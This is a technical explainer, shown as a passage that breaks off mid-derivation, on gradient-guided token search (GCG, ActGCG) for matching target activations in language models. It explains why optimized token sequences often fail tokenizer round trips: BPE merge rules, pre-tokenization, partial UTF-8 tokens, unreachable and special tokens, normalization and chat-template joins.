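# Tokenizer Round-Trip Failures and Under-Trained Tokens in Optimized Token Sequences

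## How a search finds tokens that reproduce an activation

Token search finds an input on which a language model computes a chosen internal state. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, use it to learn what kind of input a given internal state corresponds to. The search returns a list of tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model takes as input, which often looks unlike anything a person would write. Some of the oddities come from the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens and back, and others come from how the model was trained.

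### From text to activations

Take the sentence "Where is the station?" A typical tokenizer cuts it into five pieces: "Where", " is", " the", " station" and "?", with each space attached to the word after it. Every piece is an entry in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list that runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries in current models, and every entry has a number. The model therefore receives five numbers, for example 9241, 382, 290, 8750 and 30. (These are made up. Each model family has its own vocabulary and its own numbering.)

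Encoding converts text to tokens, and decoding converts tokens back to text. Decoding looks up the piece of text for each token's number and joins the pieces. Encoding needs rules because the same text can usually be split in several ways. If the vocabulary contains " stat", "ion" and " station", for example, then " station" can be written as two tokens or one, and the tokenizer's rules determine which version the model gets.

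The token numbers are only labels, so it doesn't matter that 8750 is larger than 382. The model computes with the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each of the |V| vocabulary entries and *d* columns. Each row is a vector called the token's embedding. The model first replaces the five token numbers in the example sentence with the matching five rows. Training sets the values in the rows, along with all the model's other weights.

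The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Each layer has two parts that revise the vector at every position. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small neural network transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the activation at "Where" is the same whatever follows it, while the activation at the question mark can depend on the whole sentence.

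### The search problem

A model computes activations from tokens in a single forward pass. Token search tries to go the other way, and interpretability researchers have used it for several goals. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) looked for inputs that maximize a chosen neuron or a chosen direction in activation space. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for such tasks. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the activations that a real text produced and tries to recover the text. A search could also start from a hand-edited activation and test whether any input produces an activation close to it.

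Where the goal is to match a target, the search needs a single number that measures how far off the current sequence is. The usual choice is the squared distance:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\left\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x,s)-t_{\ell,p}\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here *x* is fixed text, such as the question about the station, and *s* is the sequence being searched for, which directly follows *x* in the main case below. The vector *a* is the activation at layer ℓ and position *p* when the model runs on *x* and *s* together, and *t* is the target for that layer and position. The loss is the sum of the squared components of *a* − *t* over the chosen layers and positions. It is zero only if every activation there matches its target exactly.

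Trying every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 entries gives 10^100 sequences of twenty tokens. The search is easy in one case, when the target comes from real text and the activation at every position is known. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes this case when discussing earlier work on a procedure called SipIt. One can try each vocabulary entry at the first position until one matches, fix it, and move on to the second, so the number of trials grows only in proportion to the length of the text. This requires a target for each unknown token. If the target lies at positions after the whole unknown sequence, all the unknown tokens affect it jointly and cannot be confirmed one by one.

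There may be no token sequence that reproduces the target activation exactly. Mishra and colleagues prove that for activations edited by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, an exact match almost surely does not exist. Each token sequence produces one point in activation space at a given layer and position. The sequences are countable and the space is continuous, so almost no points in it correspond to a sequence. Counting alone does not prove the theorem, because the steering vector is computed from the model's activations, and the steered activation could in principle match one that a sequence produces. Mishra and colleagues show that the probability of this is zero for models with smooth activation functions. Their theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, and it does not establish how close a prompt can get.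 A search can therefore lower the loss but should not be expected to bring it to zero, and the practical question is whether the nearest sequence is close enough to have the same effect.

### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most of this work relies on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 in research on attacks. Its main ideas are older. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) traces it back to HotFlip, a 2018 method that used gradients to pick the most promising single swap. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) extended this to a shortlist of swaps and used it for interpretability, to find out what a model had learned in training.

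Suppose the search currently holds the five tokens of "Where is the station?" and wants to bring the loss down by changing one of them. It first runs the model forwards to get the loss and then backwards to get the gradient at each position. The gradient at position *i*, written *g*ᵢ, is a vector of *d* numbers that gives the rate at which the loss would change if one nudged each component of the embedding there. Putting vocabulary entry *w* in place of the current token *s*ᵢ changes the embedding by the difference between two rows of the table, so a linear estimate of the effect on the loss is

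$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\left(E_w-E_{s_i}\right)\cdot g_i$$

where *E* with a subscript stands for a row of the embedding matrix. The term for the current token is the same whichever replacement one considers, so for the purpose of ranking it drops out and the score of *w* is simply −*E*_w · *g*ᵢ. One matrix multiplication gives this score for the entire vocabulary at every position. Shin and colleagues use the same formula with the sign reversed, since they were maximizing a likelihood rather than minimizing a loss.

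In a toy example with two-dimensional embeddings, " station" has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient at its position is (2, −1), so their dot product is 1. Replacing " station" with " hotel", whose embedding is (1, 0), gives a dot product of 2, so the loss is estimated to rise by 1. Replacing it with " Bahnhof" (German for "station"), whose embedding is (0, 2), gives −2, so the loss is estimated to fall by 3. " Bahnhof" therefore ranks above " hotel" on the shortlist.

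GCG keeps the *k* best-scoring entries at each position. It then builds a batch of candidates. For each one, it copies the current sequence, picks a random position, and replaces the token there with a random one from that position's shortlist. A forward pass on each candidate gives its exact loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current sequence, and GCG recomputes the gradients for the next step.

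The search needs the exact test because the linear estimate is poor. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but swapping a token replaces the embedding with a different row of the table, which may be far away. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how poor the estimate is in interpretability searches that aimed to activate individual features inside the model Gemma 2 2B. They went back over finished searches for 50 features, generated new swaps along the way from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 entries, and recorded which ones helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks of the shortlist, although the very large improvements clustered near the top. The gradient is useful mainly because it occasionally shortlists an excellent swap, which the search needs many exact tests to find.

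Those tests account for most of the computation. The GCG runs in *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), a study that reconstructs inputs from a model's outputs, used 700 steps with 700 candidates each, or about 490,000 forward passes. The result also depends on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues started GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text, which suggests that many runs get stuck in the first local minimum they reach.

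The gradient, score and loss are computed from embeddings and token numbers, and no term in the formula depends on how a token is spelled or whether it could appear next to its neighbors in written text. A programmer can add such conditions separately. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely available implementation, by default discards candidates whose tokens change when decoded and re-encoded. Without constraints, GCG tends to return what Cardoso and colleagues call gibberish, a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

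An alternative to swapping tokens is to optimize the input vectors freely in embedding space, as a soft prompt, and turn each into a token by projecting it onto the nearest row of the embedding matrix. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) does this projection at every step. GCG uses real tokens throughout, so the loss it reports is always for an actual token sequence.

### ActGCG and the German-answer experiments

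Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), applies GCG to the matching problem above. The method, which he calls ActGCG, keeps nanoGCG's search rule but replaces the loss with the squared distance to a target activation. One of the behaviours he studies is answering in German, where success is easy to check.

The target comes from a steering vector. Akar took instructions and answers from Dolly, a public dataset, in matched German and English versions. He ran the model on both and averaged the difference between their activations near the end of the answer. The average is a direction that roughly represents "answer in German". He computed one vector for each of four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B).

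Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, which always puts a few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. Akar calls these the filler tokens, and he compared activations at their positions. They are identical for every prompt, and the model processes them just before it answers, whereas the answer's tokens vary from run to run. To make the target, he ran the model on a plain English prompt, added the steering vector at the filler positions with a strength of 2, and recorded the activations there. The search then had to find a suffix, a run of tokens placed after the prompt, that would give the filler tokens nearly the same activations without steering.

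For the example sentence, the model would first process "Where is the station?" with the German vector added to the filler tokens after it. ActGCG would then search for twenty tokens to put between the question mark and the filler tokens. This suffix starts as a row of x's. At each of 250 steps, the search shortlists the 256 best tokens for each position and tests 512 candidate suffixes, each with one token changed. The shortlist allows 5,120 different swaps (20 positions × 256 tokens), so each step tests at most a tenth of them. A full run tests 128,000 candidates for one prompt.

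Akar ran a separate search for each of 30 English prompts that were not used to make the steering vector. He counted an answer as German if a language-detection library classified it as German and it was not just repetition. The suffixes produced German answers for 26 of the 30 prompts (86.7%) on Gemma-2-2B and 29 (96.7%) on Qwen3-1.7B. For comparison, he ran ordinary GCG with the same settings, but its target was a fixed output instead of an activation. The model had to begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). That worked for 36.7% of prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B.

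The gap on Gemma-2-2B is 15 prompts out of 30, which is hard to attribute to chance. On Qwen3-1.7B it is four prompts, from a single random seed, and could easily be noise. Akar tried only one target phrase and says that a range of German phrases would have made a fairer comparison. So the experiment gives good evidence that matching activations works for this behaviour, and weaker evidence that it works better than optimizing for a target output.

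When Akar added the steering vector directly at the filler positions of Gemma-2-2B, with no suffix, 90% of the answers were in German. The suffixes produced a German answer on one fewer prompt. The 90% is not a strict upper limit, though Akar treats it as one, because a suffix that misses the target may still produce a German answer in some other way. Soft prompts in the same thesis slightly exceeded it. Another experiment suggests that the suffixes work largely through the intended activations. Akar measured how much each finished suffix shifted the activations at the filler tokens, averaged the shifts over the 30 prompts, and used the average as a new steering vector. At strength 2, it produced German answers 80% of the time.

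This does not contradict the theorem of Mishra and colleagues, which rules out an exact match. In the German runs that Akar tracked over time, the loss dropped quickly and changed little after about 100 steps, but an approximate match was enough to change the language of the answer.

Akar also tried starting the search from the words "Please answer in German" instead of the row of x's. Although these words already give the right instruction, the success rate stayed the same on Gemma-2-2B and fell from 96.7% to 90% on Qwen3-1.7B. His explanation is that the search does nothing to keep the tokens coherent, so the instruction soon loses its meaning as the swaps accumulate.

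An ActGCG run outputs twenty token IDs, which can have two problems. First, decoding them to text and encoding that text again may produce different tokens. Typing the suffix into a chat window requires this round trip, because the model's tokenizer encodes the text from scratch. If the search had settled on " stat" followed by "ion", the tokenizer would encode the resulting text, " station", as one token, and the model would run on a sequence the search never tested. Second, even a suffix that is unchanged by the round trip can contain under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. They have rows in the embedding matrix like all other tokens, and the scoring formula ranks them the same way. When the search picks them, a low loss may reflect the peculiarities of a few under-trained rows more than any kind of text that produces the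 target activation.

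## Why decoded text comes back as different tokens

Decoding the tokens found by a search and encoding the text again can produce different tokens. The tokenizer's merge rules cause many of these failures, and the processing steps around them cause the rest.

### Encoding, decoding and canonical sequences

Encoding a text *x* and decoding the result should give back the same text:

$$\mathrm{decode}(\mathrm{encode}(x))=x$$

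Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the resulting text may not return the original tokens, as the example of " stat" + "ion" showed. The encoder returns one fixed sequence for each text, so any other sequence that decodes to that text comes back as different tokens.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, call a token sequence canonical if it is the encoding of at least one text. To find out whether a sequence *s* is canonical, one can use the round-trip test, which decodes it, encodes the result and compares:

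$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(s))=s$$

The test gives the right answer because of the first equation. If *s* is the encoding of some text, then decoding *s* gives that text, and encoding the text gives *s* again. Conversely, if *s* passes the test, it is the encoding of its own decoded text. A second round trip changes nothing, because the first already produces a canonical sequence. Re-encoding a suffix once therefore gives a stable sequence, but it may not be the one that the search tested.

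### Running the merge rules by hand

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes. Tokenizer training then repeatedly finds a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and adds a merge rule for it to the end of a list. The shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, so a search can still select them separately.

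To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and looks for the earliest rule on the list that fits anywhere. It applies that rule at the leftmost place it fits, then repeats the search until no rule fits.

Vieira and colleagues give examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In GPT-2, merged tokens with lower numbers come from earlier merge rules. Suppose a search has found "t" followed by "he". The decoded text is "the", which the encoder splits into "t", "h" and "e". The encoder first joins "h" and "e", because the rule for "he" (token 258) is one of the earliest. A later rule joins "t" and "he" into "the" (token 1169), so the model receives one token instead of the two that the search found.

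The sequence "Th" + "ing" changes in a less obvious way. Its text is "Thing", and the encoder works through it as follows.

| Rule applied | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | T, h, i, n, g |
| i + n | T, h, in, g |
| in + g (token 278) | T, h, ing |
| h + ing (token 722) | T, hing |

The rule that joins "T" and "h" could have applied from the start, but it makes token 817 and so comes later on the list than the rule for "hing". By the time the encoder reaches it, the "h" is already part of "hing". No rule joins "T" and "hing", so the result is "T" + "hing", which is still two tokens but with the boundary moved by one letter. Unlike BPE, a tokenizer that always took the longest piece it could find from the left would have started with "Th".

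A sequence can also come back longer. GPT-2 has a token for "inging", number 14146, which is useful for words like "bringing". If a search places it after "Th", the text is "Thinging". The encoder forms "ing" twice, then joins "h" to the first "ing". The rule for "inging" joins two neighbouring "ing" tokens, but it comes much later on the list, when only one is left. The two tokens therefore come back as three, "T" + "hing" + "ing", and every token after them shifts by one position.

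### One canonical sequence among many

A text has exactly one canonical token sequence, because the encoder always gives the same result for the same text, but many other sequences usually decode to that text too. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds under GPT-2's tokenizer, according to Vieira and colleagues. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text because the choices multiply. If each token in a canonical sequence of twenty could also be written as two shorter tokens in just one way, 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences would decode to the same text, and only the canonical one would come back unchanged when that text was encoded again.

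Vieira and colleagues also point out that canonical sequences make up an exponentially shrinking share of all token sequences as the length increases. How often a search finds one depends on how quickly that share shrinks. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the merge rules leave nearly all of them unchanged because no rule joins the end of the first token to the beginning of the second. A short random sequence could therefore have a good chance of surviving decoding and re-encoding, even though a long one would not.

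### Why it is enough to check neighbouring tokens

Vieira and colleagues prove that a BPE sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical. A sequence of twenty tokens therefore survives the round trip exactly when each of its nineteen adjacent pairs would survive on its own.

If every adjacent pair of tokens in a sequence is canonical, decoding and re-encoding the sequence returns the same tokens. The encoder starts from single characters, so at first no piece crosses an original token boundary. It always applies the earliest rule that fits anywhere in the text. If a merge ever crossed a boundary, then up to and including the first such merge, each rule applied within the two tokens on either side would also be the earliest that fitted there. Encoding those two tokens' text alone would therefore produce the same merges inside them, in the same order,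 and then the same merge across the boundary. The encoder never undoes a merge, so the pair would not come back intact, which contradicts the assumption that it is canonical. No merge can therefore cross a boundary, so each token's text is encoded as it would be by itself and ends up as the original token.

Conversely, if a pair of tokens fails to round-trip on its own, some merge crosses the boundary between them. When encoding the full text, the encoder would also make that merge or another one across a boundary between the original tokens.

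Vieira and colleagues illustrate this with the word "re-tokenized", which GPT-2 encodes as "re", "-", "token" and "ized". The encoder makes one merge to build "re", four to build "token" and three to build "ized". It switches between these three parts as it follows the order of the merge rules, but it never joins letters from different parts.

The theorem assumes that every token survives the round trip on its own and that the tokenizer does nothing except apply merge rules. Vieira and colleagues say that the first assumption is a minor restriction, since one can remove any token that fails it from the vocabulary without changing how any text is encoded. Real tokenizers violate both assumptions, as later parts of this section show, but the theorem is still a good guide to most failures. It implies that failures are local. When a search swaps one token, only the pairs it forms with its left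 and right neighbors can change between canonical and non-canonical, so the search can check candidates with little computation. The theorem also implies that any contiguous part of a canonical sequence is canonical.

### How survival depends on length

Since one bad join is enough to spoil a sequence, longer sequences are more fragile. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each join is canonical with probability *q*, independently of the others. A sequence of *n* tokens then survives with probability

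$$P(\text{survives})=q^{\,n-1}$$

With *q* = 0.95 and twenty tokens, the suffix length in Akar's experiments, this comes to about 38%. With *q* = 0.8 it is about 1.4%. For the sequence to come back unchanged half the time, *q* would have to be about 0.964. Assuming independence is a simplification, because a token that merges easily with its left neighbour may also merge easily with its right one.

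In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) measured round-trip failures in text that a model generates by sampling one token at a time. These failures matter because hidden messages and watermarks in generated text can depend on the exact tokens, which the reader has to reconstruct from the text. They generated 1,000 texts for each model and length and counted how many changed in the round trip.

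| Tokens generated | Llama-2-7b (English) | Swallow-7b (Japanese) | Qwen2.5-7b (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

The failure rates at 25 tokens imply a *q* between 0.996 and 0.998, far higher than in the illustration. The simple formula works well for Llama-2-7b. Extrapolating from the model's failure rate at 25 tokens gives 48% at 400 tokens, and the measured rate is 53%.

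The results of Vieira and colleagues allow a similar calculation for GPT-2. They restricted the model to canonical sequences and measured how much better it then predicted ordinary text. The improvement depends only on how much probability the unrestricted model gave to non-canonical sequences. For the smallest GPT-2 model it was 1.9 bits per text, which implies that about 27% (2 to the power −1.9) of the model's own samples, which could be up to 1,024 tokens long, were canonical. The non-canonical pairs it produced most often included ordinary words split into the wrong tokens, such as " normal" + "ized" and " inspect" + "or".

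Some newer models have much lower failure rates. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in three settings, which were addition problems and school-level word problems with and without a chat template. For the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4.1% of the answers to word problems came back as different tokens without the template and 5.2% with it. The rate was below 0.4% for every other combination of model and setting. These answers were short, at most 24 tokens for addition and 200 for the word problems, and answers to arithmetic problems rarely need unusual words.

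Dong and Qin also classified the changes. Of the 274 stretches of text that came back as different tokens, 201 had merged into fewer tokens, as when "t" + "he" became "the". Another 65 had a boundary in a new place, as when "H" + "AVING" came back as "HAV" + "ING". The other 8 came back as more tokens.

None of these studies measured sequences from a gradient-guided search, where the survival rate is probably lower. Models are trained only on canonical sequences and so tend to produce them, whereas a search that only minimizes a distance between activations has no such tendency. Even models don't always favor the canonical sequence. For the opening of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter, GPT-2 gave the canonical sequence 2.7% of the probability it assigned to that text and ranked three other sequences higher.

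Yan and Murawaki also tested which of the 64 most probable next tokens at each step would break the round trip. For Llama-2-7b, 1.5% of these tokens would have broken it, but together they had only 0.18% of the probability, so sampling from the model would rarely pick one. If tokens were chosen at random from the 64, 1.5% of choices would fail, and about three quarters of twenty-token sequences would survive. A gradient search does not choose at random from plausible continuations either. It often puts word fragments side by side, and merge rules can join two fragments that have no space between them. The survival rate probably varies a good deal between models and targets, so researchers have to measure it for each search.

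### Splitting the text before the merges

Most BPE tokenizers first split text into chunks using a hand-written pattern, a step called pre-tokenization, and then apply the merge rules only within each chunk. In GPT-2, a chunk is roughly a word, a number or a run of punctuation, along with the space before it. This makes some joins between tokens safe. For example, " is" followed by " the" can never merge, whatever the merge rules, because the space before "the" always starts a new chunk.

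The chunks can also depend on text further away, and then the token-pair theorem fails, as Vieira and colleagues found with line breaks in GPT-2. If a text consists of "Hi," and two line breaks, the tokenizer puts both line breaks in one chunk and merges them into a single token, number 628. If the letter "I" follows, each line break gets its own chunk and stays a separate token, number 198. This happens because the pattern separates the last whitespace character before a word from any whitespace preceding it. That character is usually a space, which belongs with the word, but the pattern treats a line break the same way.

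A pair of single line-break tokens is therefore canonical before "I" but not at the end of a text. A filter that tests the pair alone would wrongly reject the first case. Vieira and colleagues worked around this by running their pair test on ordinary encoded text and adding the pairs it wrongly rejected to a list of exceptions. These exceptions occasionally let through a sequence that comes back as different tokens, because a listed pair may be canonical in one place but not in another.

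Pre-tokenization can also split text where its designers did not intend. GPT-2's pattern has a special case for the possessive ending, which splits "OpenAI's" into "OpenAI" and "'s". The special case fails after an abbreviation that ends in a full stop, because the pattern groups the full stop with the apostrophe, so "Inc.'s" becomes "Inc", ".'" and "s". If a search put the "'s" token after a full stop, decoding and re-encoding the text would replace it with different tokens, although it survives after most words.

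### Incomplete characters

Computers usually store text as UTF-8, which represents each character by one to four bytes. Unaccented English letters take one byte, most Chinese and Japanese characters take three, and emoji generally take four. Many current tokenizers apply BPE to the bytes, so they can encode any text with only 256 basic tokens. However, the merge rules don't depend on where characters begin and end, so some tokens, called partial UTF-8 tokens, contain only part of a character.

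The hugging-face emoji, for example, consists of four bytes. If a token sequence ends after the third, the decoder has no valid text to return, and a strict decoder would stop with an error. Vieira and colleagues warn that popular libraries such as Hugging Face's transformers and OpenAI's tiktoken instead suppress the error by dropping the stray bytes or substituting the replacement character, which usually appears as a question mark in a black diamond. The encoder then turns the resulting text into valid tokens that are unrelated to the original ones. Many different partial tokens decode to the same replacement character, so the text is not enough to identify which one the search had found.

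Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how models handle incomplete tokens in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. They counted these tokens in five vocabularies, along with the pairs that complete each other and come back as the same two tokens after decoding and re-encoding.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Partial tokens | Pairs that survive |
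|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.0 | 102,000 | 1,222 | 36,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1,224 | 71,000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 131,000 | 1,307 | 135,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,000 | 1,320 | 39,000 |
| Command R | 255,000 | 2,956 | 1,479,000 |

Partial tokens make up about 1% of each vocabulary, so twenty tokens picked at random would include at least one partial token 18% of the time. A partial token can survive decoding and re-encoding only if its neighbours supply the missing bytes. In Llama 3.1, fewer than 5% of the possible ordered pairs of partial tokens complete each other in this way.

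In one of Jang and colleagues' examples, the tokenizer encodes the string サーミ能 as such a pair. The Japanese character ミ has three bytes. The first token contains サー and the first two bytes of ミ, and the second contains the last byte of ミ and all of 能. Neither token decodes to valid text alone, but together they do. So it would be a mistake to remove all partial tokens just because they fail the round trip on their own. These tokens also violate the theorem's assumption that every token survives the round trip alone. Vieira and colleagues avoid the conflict by using their own version of BPE, which decodes to bytes and encodes from bytes, so partial tokens behave like any others. The problem remains in a chat window, which accepts only text.

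Partial tokens also explain why some failures are temporary. When a model generated a token that broke the round trip, the problem had disappeared by the end of the text in 88% of cases for Qwen2.5-7b and 82% for Swallow-7b, but only 9% for Llama-2-7b. Yan and Murawaki note that Qwen2.5-7b and Swallow-7b often output partial UTF-8 tokens, and the next token may supply the rest of the character. This may be why Qwen2.5-7b's failure rate grows more slowly with length than the simple formula predicts, reaching 66% at 400 tokens instead of 78%. A text of any length can stop in the middle of a character, so these failures make up a larger share of the failures in short texts.

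### Unreachable tokens

Some tokens decode to valid text, but the tokenizer never produces them when it encodes that text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these tokens unreachable. They tested for this by decoding each token in a vocabulary, encoding the text again and checking whether the result was the same token ID. They excluded partial UTF-8 tokens, for which this test does not work.

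Most unreachable tokens result from mistakes in the tokenizer's configuration or from conflicts between the learned vocabulary and tokens that developers added by hand. Cohere's Command R has over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all added by hand. A search can select these tokens, but the tokenizer never produces them from text that a user types. For the same reason, the model did not encounter them in training, and Land and Bartolo's measurements confirm that they are untrained.

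The vocabularies of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral include a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, as a fallback for characters that have no token of their own. A letter like "a" already has an ordinary token, so the fallback token for its byte is redundant. Decoding the fallback token gives "a", which is then encoded as the ordinary token. The two tokens look identical when printed, but they have different rows in the embedding matrix and may have very different effects on a model's activations.

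Yi 9B, a Chinese-English model, has just three unreachable tokens, all Chinese phrases that contain Mao Zedong's name. In OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks. OLMo's tokenizer appears to turn runs of several spaces into other tokens before any merge rule can combine the spaces with a line break.

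A sequence containing an unreachable token almost always fails the round trip, whatever the surrounding tokens are. Unreachable tokens are easier to handle than bad pairs because one can list them once per tokenizer and exclude them from the search. The list is not quite exact, because each token is tested alone and pre-tokenization can depend on context. For example, GPT-2's token for two line breaks passes the test but re-encodes as different tokens when a word follows it.

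### Special tokens

Models also have special tokens, which developers define by hand to mark things like the start of a text or the end of a user's message. These tokens usually bypass pre-tokenization and the merge rules. A sequence containing them survives a round trip only if the decoder and encoder settings match. The decoder may print a special token as a short code in brackets or leave it out. The encoder may read that code as one special token or as ordinary punctuation and letters. It may also add its own start marker.

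Yan and Murawaki found that Llama-2-7b generated start and end markers fairly often, and that these caused lasting failures under the tokenizer's default settings. Land and Bartolo found special tokens for HTML tags in Gemma and Yi that were unreachable because pre-tokenization split the tags before the tokenizer could match them. Google's Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

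Ordinary tokens can also turn into a special token. A few answers in Dong and Qin's samples spelled out a special token's string in ordinary tokens. Encoding that text again can produce the special token itself, which has a completely different function. Dong and Qin excluded these cases from their failure rates. In a token search, the simplest precaution is to exclude special tokens from the shortlist, but the search can still produce the same string from ordinary tokens.

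### Normalization and spaces

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, often has more than one way to write the same text. The letter "é" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look the same on screen. Some tokenizers normalize text before encoding it, replacing such variants with one standard form. The Qwen tokenizers use a form called NFC, which combines a letter and its accent into one character where possible.

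If a search on a Qwen model chooses a token that ends in "e" and then a token for the combining accent, decoding produces the two-part "é". The encoder replaces it with the one-part version and returns a different token. This happens without any merge rule, and the two versions look the same. Normalization also breaks the guarantee at the beginning of this section, because text that contains the two-part "é" changes when it is encoded and decoded. Other forms of normalization change more. NFKC, for example, replaces the ligature "ﬁ", a single character, with an "f" and an "i".

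Spaces can also change the tokens, since most tokenizers have different tokens for "station" and " station". Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space to the start of every text before encoding and removes it when decoding. A sequence that starts with the token for "body", without a space, therefore comes back starting with " body". In Yan and Murawaki's main example, the model generates " no" + "body". The decoded text is "nobody", which the tokenizer encodes as the single token " nobody" after adding the space back.

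Some tokens can fail to come back if there is a space before them. GPT-4's tokenizer, which several other models have adopted, allows a word token to start with a punctuation mark. One example from Land and Bartolo is "$PostalCodesNL", evidently from computer code. After a space, pre-tokenization groups the dollar sign with the space instead of the word, so the original token does not come back.

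Software libraries may also clean up decoded text, for example by deleting a space before a full stop. Dong and Qin turned this feature off before checking that their sequences decoded to the same text. A search program that leaves it on can reject sequences that would otherwise have passed the check, or print text that differs from what the tokens represent.

### Differences between implementations

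A model may have several tokenizer programs that are supposed to behave identically but do not always agree. For example, Hugging Face's library has "fast" and "slow" versions of many tokenizers, written in different programming languages. The developers of Yi told Land and Bartolo that users should avoid the fast version. For StableLM2, the slow version caused problems. StableLM2 splits numbers into single digits, so the multi-digit tokens it inherited from an older vocabulary should all have been unreachable. The reachability test at first found them reachable because of a configuration error, which the developers fixed by disabling the slow version.

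Updates to a tokenizer library can have the same effect. Land and Bartolo traced some of OLMo's unreachable whitespace tokens to a change in version 0.14 of one such library. Many of these tokens appeared in the training data, so an earlier version could presumably produce them. A token sequence could therefore be canonical for the version that prepared the training data but not for the one a researcher uses later. A round-trip test is valid only for the program, version and settings it was run with, so these should match the ones that will later encode the text for the model.

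### Joins with the surrounding text

A searched sequence is usually only part of the input. In the example from the previous section, it follows the question "Where is the station?" and precedes the tokens of the chat template. Its first and last tokens can merge with this fixed text, even if the sequence comes back unchanged when decoded and re-tokenized on its own. If the sequence starts with "!" and the vocabulary contains "?!", the tokenizer may replace the last token of the prompt and the first token of the sequence with that single token.

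Under the token-pair theorem, a sequence of twenty tokens between two pieces of ordinary text has 21 joins instead of 19, because its first and last tokens also join the surrounding text. With the invented probability of 0.95 for each join, the chance that the sequence comes back as the same tokens falls from 38% to 34%. Chat templates often place a special token directly after the user's message. The tokenizer separates special tokens before it merges anything, so the last token of the suffix can't merge with what follows it.

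Dong and Qin measured how often such joins fail in worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which contain markers where a calculator inserts its result. They compared encoding the two sides of each marker separately with encoding them together. The tokens changed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries (about 0.2%), and in every case the equals sign before the result had merged with a decimal point or minus sign at its start. The rate is very low, but these boundaries almost always have an equals sign on one side and a number on the other, whereas a search can put any token next to the prompt.

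The fixed text can also affect tokens that it does not merge with. A GPT-2 suffix that ends with the token for two line breaks passes the round-trip test on its own, but once a word follows, the tokenizer encodes the same characters as two separate line breaks. Some chat templates also remove spaces and line breaks from the beginning and end of a user's message, which would delete such a token altogether. Dong and Qin constructed six conversations to test what happens when a program applies a chat template again to decoded text, and the text stayed the same in only two of them. A round-trip test therefore has to build the complete prompt as the model's software would, encode it, and check that the suffix's tokens appear unchanged in the expected place.

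## What re-tokenizing does to the activation

When a round trip changes the tokens a search has chosen, the model may still respond to the text in the same way, because a change of tokens usually preserves most of the text's meaning. The change is likely to harm the match to the target activation more than it affects the response.

### What changes inside the model

Suppose a search has found a suffix that includes " stat" followed by "ion", and re-tokenizing the text merges these two into the single token " station". The model now looks up one row of the embedding matrix instead of two. Nothing in the model's design makes the row for " station" equal to the sum or average of the other two. Training adjusted each row separately, in the contexts where that token appeared.

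The suffix also shrinks to nineteen tokens, so every token after the merge moves one position earlier, and models use positions when they compute attention. The attention weights at each position must also add up to one, so the model divides them differently when there is one token fewer. Activations before the merge stay the same, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. Activations after it generally change, even at unchanged tokens.

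In Akar's experiments, the target activations are at the filler tokens, which follow the suffix, so a change anywhere in the suffix can affect all of them. Comparing the activations before and after re-tokenizing requires matching each filler token with itself. The filler tokens have all moved, so comparing by position number would match the first with the second.

The distance between the old and new activations limits how much the match can change. Let *s* be the suffix that the search found and *r* the suffix after the round trip. Let *a*(*s*) and *a*(*r*) be the activations at all the chosen layers and positions, joined into one long vector, and let *t* be the target. The triangle inequality gives

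$$\bigl|\lVert a(r)-a(s)\rVert-\lVert a(s)-t\rVert\bigr|\;\le\;\lVert a(r)-t\rVert\;\le\;\lVert a(r)-a(s)\rVert+\lVert a(s)-t\rVert$$

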